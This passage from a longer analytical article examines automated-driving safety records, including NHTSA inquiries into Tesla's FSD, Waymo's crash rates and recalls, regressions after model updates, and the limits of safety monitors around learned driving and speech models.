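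Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA suspected the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but the summary does not describe it. Investigators can spot a cluster at one junction more easily than the same number of failures scattered across the country, so faults tied to a particular place may be over-represented in the reports.

By 3 December 2025 the count had reached 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Of the 22 new reports, 18 were owners' complaints. News of the inquiry may have prompted more owners to complain, so the increase does not show that the software was getting worse.

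Tesla needed more time to answer NHTSA's questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) says Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation and still had 8,313 results to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions about each incident at a rate of ten incidents a week. NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February 2026.

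Similar allegations have continued with newer software. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026), a driver says that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis and lists four incidents and no crashes. These are allegations about a handful of events, so they are weak evidence of how often newer versions break traffic rules.

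### When the cameras can't see

NHTSA's other inquiry, which began in October 2024, concerns glare and airborne obscurants such as dust or fog. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) summarises the first stage, in which NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

When Tesla began to switch its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

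The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would probably not have changed the other six.

Transport Topics reported that NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for seeking a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and six more incidents. NHTSA was concerned that the detection software failed both before and after the update, and still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Both inquiries appear to have still been open in early December 2026, and neither seems to have led to a recall.

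The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing these crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them for part of the period. Electrek reported that NHTSA was also running a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

The low-visibility inquiry is weak evidence about end-to-end learning. The fatal crash came before the release of version 12, so it involved software that still relied on hand-written driving code. The loss of radar is an obvious alternative explanation, because radar can often detect a vehicle through glare or dust that blinds a camera. An engineered pipeline with the same cameras could miss the same vehicle. The fault NHTSA is investigating is also in the software that should warn the driver. Like a speech recogniser's confidence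 scores, this software seems least reliable when people most need it, and it may have changed little when Tesla replaced the driving code.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. They had driven 271.3 million miles without one through June 2026, according to Waymo. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

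In total, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The mix of crashes was different too:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often the Waymo was the car behind.

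The human figure is an estimate. Waymo assumed that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusted the human figure to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result with less data, about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The second figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes and varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

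These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but the human benchmark excludes freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene. Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a collision, such as a car driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anything.

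### Why the records don't isolate the design

Comparing Tesla's red-light crashes with Waymo's 15 injury crashes at junctions doesn't show that end-to-end learning is dangerous. Waymo publishes a crash rate, while NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla contain only counts of reported incidents, without the mileage needed to calculate one. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, work in limited areas and drive without a supervisor. Waymo's software isn't a clear example of an engineered pipeline either, since it too uses jointly trained models, and people dispute how different the two companies' designs are.

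Comparing Tesla with its own past would avoid some of these problems, but the public records don't allow that either. Both inquiries cover cars labelled "FSD (Beta)", an earlier name, as well as "FSD (Supervised)". US companies must report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, and Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 such reports, about 85% of the industry's total. But Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla blacks out the software version and the description of the crash in virtually all of them. Outsiders therefore can't separate crashes before version 12 from those after it.

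The reports also do not establish what caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. According to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame. Similar caution applies to the three other fatal crashes in Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), where the system in use may have been either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance.

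Tesla's own safety statistics have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out crashes that the software caused. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, so it would not count a crash that happened six seconds after the driver took over from a car heading for trouble. A letter from two US senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), raises this and several other objections. Tesla compared its crashes in which an airbag inflated with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which includes many milder ones. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features. And Tesla may receive no data about a severe crash that destroys the car's communication equipment.

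Human supervision makes a before-and-after comparison harder still. Let e be the number of dangerous errors the software makes per million miles, and c the share that the driver corrects in time. The number of incidents per million miles is then

e × (1 − c).

Suppose an old version of the driving software makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers correct 95% of them, which leaves 0.5 incidents. A new version makes only 4, but drivers have come to trust it and correct only 80%, which leaves 0.8. Incidents have risen by 60% even though the software makes 60% fewer dangerous errors. An incident count alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the software got worse.

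### What data would isolate it

NHTSA's December 2025 request to Tesla comes close to a list of what investigators would need. It asks for the following:

- the miles driven each month with FSD on and off
- the software version and map data in use at each incident
- a timeline from 30 seconds before each violation that led to an alleged crash, with the traffic light the car detected, the path it planned, every alert, and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals
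- Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

The timelines could help distinguish a red light the car misread from one it detected but did not stop for. They might still be misleading, because a jointly trained model can correctly identify an obstacle and still drive toward it, as TransFuser++ did in simulation.

The request covers mileage by month but not by software version, so investigators would have to work out from release dates which version drove the miles. This is difficult if several versions are on the road at once.

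Even with complete records, we could only compare one release with another, and a release can change the training data, the warnings and the design at once. A randomised trial would be much more informative. Tesla could give two approved versions to randomly chosen owners of the same model over the same months, and record every mile, crash and driver intervention. The two groups would then have similar roads, weather and drivers.

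Tesla's fleet could drive enough miles for such a trial. To distinguish a halving of the incident rate from chance, researchers would need roughly 50 incidents in one group and 25 in the other. If the worse version had one incident per million miles, each group would have to drive about 50 million miles. The total of 100 million miles is about 30 miles for each of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's latest count.

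To isolate the effect of architecture, the two versions would also have to use the same cameras and training recordings. One version might be a single network, while the other might train its perception on the same data but use a separate planner and hand-written traffic rules. Few companies would build both to the standard needed for public roads, so closed-loop simulation is the more realistic way to compare them.

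### How long a driver has to react

Tesla requires drivers using FSD to pay full attention and be ready to take over, and they remain legally responsible for the driving. NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations therefore focuses on whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that drivers can't supervise it effectively. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. In some cases, the car moved into an oncoming lane, giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene.

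If a car waiting at a red light, 10 metres short of the crossing traffic, sets off at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, and the driver can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the driver has about 2.7 seconds to press the brake and still stop in time. Before braking, the driver must notice the movement, check the light and decide that the car is making a mistake. An attentive driver can probably do this in time, but one who has glanced at a passenger may brake too late.

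The margin is smaller at high speed. A car travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop, so an alert about a stationary vehicle hidden in glare has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. With only one second's warning, the driver would hit the vehicle before starting to brake.

Engineered pipelines can also warn too late. In Tempe, Uber's pipeline sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But a pipeline contains information that could warn the driver earlier. If a screen shows that the car has read a red light as green, the driver could notice the error before the car moves. Developers would have to add such a screen to a car run by a single learned network, and it would help only if it matched what the network was about to do. The driver also has to look away from the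 road to read the screen.

Drivers may stop watching a system they rarely have to correct, as happened in Tempe, and IIHS warns that many trust partial automation too much. As the software improves, drivers also get less practice at taking over.

Supervising drivers are best at catching errors that develop slowly, such as a drift towards the edge of the lane or a long hesitation at a junction. They correct many of these before harm occurs, so such errors rarely appear in crash reports. The errors that do appear are more often sudden, or happened while the driver was not paying attention. A supervised fleet's crash reports therefore give a distorted picture of the mistakes the same software would make with nobody at the wheel.

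## Finding the cause of a fault and making the repair hold

Outsiders can rarely tell from a crash report which part of a driving system failed. Developers have a better chance, because they can rerun the software on recorded data and change one thing at a time. This search is much easier in an engineered pipeline than in a model without interfaces.

### Replacing one module's output

Engineers can find the weak module in a pipeline by replacing one module's output with the known correct output on test cases, running the later modules as usual, and measuring how much the final error falls.

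Suppose a driving pipeline with modules for perception, prediction and planning faces 1,000 simulated hazards and collides in 100 of them. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, and the other road users follow a script, so their future paths are also known.

| Output that the engineer corrects | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Perception's list of objects | 40 |
| Prediction's list of future paths | 25 |

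Perfect perception prevents 60 of the 100 collisions. Perfect predictions prevent those 60 and 15 more, because the planner in this simple chain works only from the predicted paths. The other 25 happen even when the planner has perfect information. An engineer would probably start with perception, though even flawless perception would leave 40 collisions.

Substitution finds one place where a repair would be enough, but there may be others. In Tempe, either a stable "pedestrian" label or an unbroken tracking history would have helped Uber's software predict the woman's path.

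*Bench2Drive-Plan* used substitution to compare how a planner drives when given exact scene data and when given camera features. Engineers cannot do this anywhere inside NVIDIA's steering network, because its layers pass along thousands of numbers and nobody can write down what those numbers should be for a particular picture of a road.

Engineers can still alter a model's inputs, as Li, Yu and colleagues did with blank images, or erase internal values, as Billa did with speech models. These experiments help show what a model relies on, but they don't identify a faulty step, because there is no agreed correct output for each step inside the model.

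A structured learned system falls in between. It may produce a readable list of objects, but its planner may also receive internal vectors from the perception network. If an engineer corrects only the list, the original mistake can still reach the planner through the vectors.

### Editing an entry or retraining a model

The recogniser that turned "Symphony Orchestra" into "simple your stroke" had no dictionary entry for "symphony". An engineer could add the word with its pronunciation, give it a probability in the language model, and rerun the sentence. The new entry could cause errors elsewhere, but mostly in speech that sounds like "symphony". Similarly, a new phrase-table entry for *Krankenhausverwaltung* affects only sentences that contain the word.

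To teach an end-to-end recogniser the same word, developers would normally collect recordings that contain it and train the model further. This training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other words, so it can change how the model recognises any of them. More data does not always repair the fault, as the inertia problem in driving shows.

A large advantage of retraining is that varied new recordings can improve a model's handling of many words, including some that nobody thought to list, whereas a dictionary entry repairs only one. Developers can combine the two approaches. Google's first end-to-end recogniser on a phone had an added component that made it favour expected phrases, and engineers could change the list of phrases without retraining the recogniser.

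### Updates that break what used to work

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail on cases it used to get right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each of these cases a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

(cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all test cases).

A positive flip is the reverse, a case the new model corrects. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can improve only slightly even when there are many flips of both kinds.

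Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training pictures but different random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If the first classifier alone was right on half of those, replacing it with the second would cause new errors on 5.2% of the pictures without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one still caused new errors on 3%.

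Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in text classification. They started with BERT-base, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and replaced it with other models. These are their results on judging whether two questions mean the same thing:

| Replacement | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
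| BERT-base, new random seed | −0.20 | 2.32% |
| BERT-large | +0.35 | 2.82% |
| RoBERTa-base | +0.52 | 1.98% |
| ELECTRA-base | +0.59 | 3.20% |

On a test of about 40,000 question pairs, the move to BERT-large therefore fixed roughly 1,270 answers and broke 1,130, for a net gain of 140. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see a slight improvement and miss that the product had become worse for users who depended on the answers that broke.

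Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs and made it heavier on examples the old model had got right. When they trained the same network twice, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate at about 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut negative flips to 1.70% but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

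In Xie and colleagues' tests, similar methods reduced negative flips by 21% to 56% on average. But on one task, the penalty raised the negative flip rate from 3.6% to 4.3%.

Later work found the problem in harder tasks too. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) covers models whose output has several connected parts, such as an analysis of a sentence's grammar. In some updates, about three in ten of the new model's errors were on cases the old model had got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that learn new categories. The method preserves how strongly the old model favoured the right answer, but developers must train an extra reference model.

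These studies show what happens when developers replace one learned model with another. They don't compare end-to-end models with pipelines, and a pipeline with a retrained module would also have negative flips. The two designs differ in how engineers can look for these flips. A unit test checks one small part of a program against a known correct output. Xie and colleagues argue that such tests are infeasible for large neural networks, which don't divide into parts with separate functions. Developers can still test the whole model on a set of important cases, but they will find only the failures those cases cover.

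### Pipelines become entangled too

Modules with clear interfaces can still depend on each other in ways that nobody planned. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this problem with the motto "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of its examples, a second model learns to correct the original model's errors, and improving the original model can then make the whole system worse.

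The recogniser that always wrote "Pression" for "Prashanth" could lead to this problem. Suppose engineers add a module that changes every "Pression" to "Prashanth", and a colleague later retrains the recogniser to write both names correctly. The correction module will then write "Prashanth" for anyone who really is called Pression. Each module works as its designer intended, so either one would pass a test on its own.

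Waymo gives entanglement as a reason for merging modules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, but it rejects a pure end-to-end design and uses a separate validation layer to check the paths its driving software proposes.

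### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), one car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

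Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

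The fault was therefore both a regression and a case of entanglement, because a change to prediction had disrupted an older feature that used the predictions. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They then changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

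Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a school district letter dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place, including one in which a student was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. To check that claim, one would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed.

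In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "two or three" more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January. A short test can miss a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 100, it has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 test encounters without a mistake. Engineers would need about 300 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100.

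One later violation had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin met a bus loading students on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

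The November repair changed how the software ranked two goals, so it could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. Investigators found the mistake quickly because they could read the question and the answer. But a readable interface doesn't stop a wrong value from passing through it, and the car acted on the answer although the bus was still showing its signals.

An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning." Waymo's cars share their software, so a repair can reach the whole fleet within days, but every car keeps the fault if the repair doesn't work.

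In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The repair did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the period after the update was much longer.

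NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's second episode began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. These closures had been planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures.

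On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, which brought the total to 13. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the cars' entry into construction zones to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which leaves the cause open. An engineer with a readable list of detected objects could distinguish these two faults by checking whether a car had registered the cones and driven between them anyway. Waymo may have done this for each of the 13 cars, but the report doesn't give the number of cars with each fault, and its field for the cause is blank.

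The June remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also expanded remote assistance. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will remain until Waymo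 shows that it has fixed the problem.

Fifteen of these 16 entries into construction zones happened in groups of three or more on a single day. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same layout of signs and cones. One unusual closure can therefore cause several failures before engineers respond to the first.

### Quick fixes and the question of architecture

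Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, criticised Waymo's repairs in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026). He argues that with flooded roads, school buses and construction zones, Waymo kept driving after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and a recall came only after prominent news coverage. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent review after the first construction-zone incident on 11 April.

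Some of the quick fixes changed where the cars drove instead of how they drove. For flooded roads, NHTSA records that Waymo tightened weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy while it developed a full one. Koopman doubts that a company can track every hazard well enough for such restrictions to work. The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents support him, since knowing more about planned closures does little to help a car that fails to respond to cones in front of it.

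Regulators also seem to have prompted at least one of the recalls. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a fix for the school bus problem and would file a recall. Eight days later, Waymo decided to file the recall.

Waymo has defended its repairs in statements to the press. It told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" around school buses since the update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). After the California ban, it called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also points to its low overall crash rate, which is compatible with Koopman's criticism because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat a mistake that its developer has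 said is fixed.

Koopman also asks whether the difficulty is a "surprise downside" of a switch to end-to-end learning. The records aren't enough to tell. Waymo's system is not purely end-to-end, and Waymo says the first school bus fault arose when a change to one function disrupted another, which is a classic pipeline problem. The January violation followed a human error. The construction-zone fault might fit his suspicion better, because the filing doesn't distinguish between failing to recognise the zone and choosing the wrong priority, but either could happen in an engineered pipeline.

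Waymo was also driving about two million miles a week by October 2025, enough to expose rare faults that a smaller fleet might never encounter. To test Koopman's idea, investigators would need to know how often Waymo's repairs failed before and after it merged its modules, relative to the number of buses and construction zones its cars encountered. The recall filings don't include these figures.

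## Checks and structure put back around learned models

When Waymo merged its many small modules into a few large models, it kept some human-readable intermediate outputs and added a check on each path before the car follows it. Other developers have put similar structure around learned drivers, speech recognisers and translators. These additions stop many errors, but a check that relies on the same wrong information as the model can miss the resulting error.

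### Waymo's design, step by step

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two encoders that feed one decoder. The first encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects with their attributes. It also produces embeddings, which are learned vectors that carry details no engineer chose in advance.

The second encoder is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model and its own driving data. It is slower than the first encoder and helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, so a system that checked only for free space might drive past the fire. The second encoder can prompt the car to take another route or turn around.

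The decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map of the road, and propose paths for the car. Waymo trains the encoders and decoder together. The models in the cars are smaller versions that Waymo trained to imitate larger ones.

According to Waymo, a separate layer in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that violates them or risks a collision.

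The readable objects and road layout make this check easier, make simulation more efficient, and let software score a simulated drive. Engineers can test the first encoder alone by comparing its list with the objects known to be in a scene, as Understanding AI points out. But the decoder also receives the embeddings, and Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. A correct list is therefore good evidence that the encoder works, but weaker evidence that the planned path is right.

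The validation layer is also more complicated than a list of rules. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo also describes the layer as independent, but the decoder supplies some of the signals for checking paths, so the layer may share some of the decoder's mistakes. Waymo does not give the share of dangerous paths that the layer stops in either of its accounts.

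### Designs at GM, NVIDIA and Bosch

General Motors, which owned Cruise, now favours a design much like Waymo's. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared encoders that turn sensor data into embeddings, and perception decoders that turn the embeddings into readable maps and tracks of moving objects. The path generator receives both the embeddings and the readable outputs. Guardrails then check each path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins.

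Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard driving software, contrasts this with putting guardrails around a pure end-to-end model. He writes that guardrails also improve safety, but that engineers still can't easily tell why the model chose a path. His post explains the design but reports no crash rates or test results to show that it is safer.

GM also uses the readable outputs in training, to reward progress and penalise collisions. However, a training penalty cannot block an unsafe path while the car is driving. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that the planning constraints in VAD, the camera-based research planner, apply only during training. They make bad paths rarer, but nothing stops the car from following one.

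NVIDIA keeps more of the old pipeline. Its DRIVE AV software runs an end-to-end model alongside a second, safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning. If the end-to-end model fails to detect a cyclist, the second system may still do so, although a dirty camera could affect both.

Readable interfaces can also lose their meaning during joint training. Bosch has separate blocks for perception, sensor fusion and planning, and can train them together. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida reports that Bosch's technology chief, Mathias Pillin, presents the way the interfaces adapt during training as an advantage. But if training can change what crosses an interface, engineers can no longer assume they know what the values mean. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable the interfaces were.

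### What a check can catch

A check can catch only paths that conflict with the checker's own information, such as one that runs through a detected car or takes a bend too fast. If that information is wrong, an unsafe path can pass. In Tempe, Uber's software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. That plan would have passed a collision check that used the same classification.

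Giving the checker its own perception can also make it too complex to verify. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a good monitor should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (intervening only when necessary) and sound (keeping the car safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They think a conventional monitor for an automated car can have only two of these properties, because a monitor that is both honest and sound needs sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

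Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes as well as cars, so a simple monitor that brakes whenever a few pulses return from nearby will stop for snow. One that waits for many such pulses may miss a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow in software would help, but it would add the complexity the monitor was supposed to avoid.

Chow and colleagues instead propose making the driving software prove that its path is clear. The software selects lidar readings that reached beyond the car's stopping distance and passes them to the monitor. The sensor digitally signs the readings so that the software can't alter them. The monitor checks only that the readings are genuine and that they cover the lane ahead densely enough. If the software has overlooked a stopped car, it won't find enough clear readings in that part of the lane to pass the check.

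The method was tested on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti standing in for snow. It still depends on working sensors, and even clear readings can't rule out that someone is about to step into the lane.

False alarms matter because a car makes so many plans. If it makes ten a second and the monitor rejects one good plan in 100,000, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. Uber's engineers responded to the risk of false alarms by delaying braking.

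Current monitors also miss many failures. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several on a driving model that writes a reasoning trace before it plans a path. The ordinary safety monitors each flagged between zero and four of the nine unsafe plans. Monitors that checked whether the path matched the written reasoning could flag more, but they raised many false alarms on the 91 other plans. Even a perfect version of this check would have missed two of the nine, because those unsafe paths matched the reasoning.

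A monitor can also learn which plans tend to end in a crash. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes monitors that learn this from the planner's outputs and trigger the brakes in closed-loop simulation. These monitors don't need accurate predictions of other road users, which rule-based checks require and an end-to-end planner may not provide.

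When a monitor rejects a plan, the car needs a safer alternative. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, points out that detection alone cannot prevent harm. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, which was its standard response to a minor collision.

### When the checker shares the fault

Suppose a model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 plans, and a checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the checker's misses are independent of whatever caused the bad path, a dangerous path gets through once in a million plans:

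1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose half of the dangerous paths come from a perception fault that the checker shares, such as a cyclist missing from the list of objects that both use. The checker misses all of these, and 1% of the rest. The rate becomes

1/10,000 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 1/20,000,

which is about 50 times worse.

Making the checker better at catching the other dangerous paths would barely help. Even if it missed only 0.1% of them, the rate would still be about one in 20,000. Reducing the shared faults from a half to a quarter of the total would lower the rate to about one in 39,000. Even if the checker shared only 1% of the faults, dangerous paths would get through about twice as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

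Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, designs its systems to fail independently. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe three of them. A "primary" predicts something, such as the position of the lane, a "guardian" checks whether the prediction is valid, and a "fallback" makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's prediction if it passes the guardian's check, and the fallback's otherwise.

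A single failure can't produce a wrong result, because at least two of the three systems have to fail. If each fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong result is

3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at one in 1,000, that is about three in a million.

To make failures more independent, Mobileye uses one subsystem with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says this also reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The saving comes from multiplying the subsystems' failure rates. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would fail at once only once in 100 million hours. But testing each subsystem alone can't show whether the failures are independent. Heavy fog could impair both, and the training data for both could lack the same rare object. For this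 reason, *Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that training one network on all the sensors wastes some of their redundancy. In their simplified mathematical example, the radar and lidar signals are easy to learn from and the camera signal is hard. The network soon gets nearly everything right using the easy signals, so it has few mistakes left from which to learn to use the camera. They state a theorem that training can stay stuck for a long time at the error rate of a single sensor, while separately trained systems that take a majority vote do much better. Their analysis shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it affects real driving networks.

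### Filters around speech recognisers

OpenAI built checks into the software around Whisper from the beginning. One detects loops by compressing the transcript, since repetitive text compresses unusually well. If a passage shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, or if its tokens have a low average probability, the software transcribes it again with more randomness. Another check detects silence by combining Whisper's estimate that nobody is speaking with the average probability of the tokens.

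*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that these and other measures reduced the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. Silence detection accounted for 0.4 percentage points of the reduction. Transcribing suspicious passages again made no measurable difference when the software already used beam search. The paper calls the measures a "workaround" for the model's noisy predictions.

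An external speech detector can do much more when a recording has long stretches without speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noises before the speech, after it, or both. They then compared several filters:

| Filter | Word error rate |
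|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 8.0% |
| Removal of loops and known invented phrases | 17.1% |
| Silero detector and removal combined | 6.5% |

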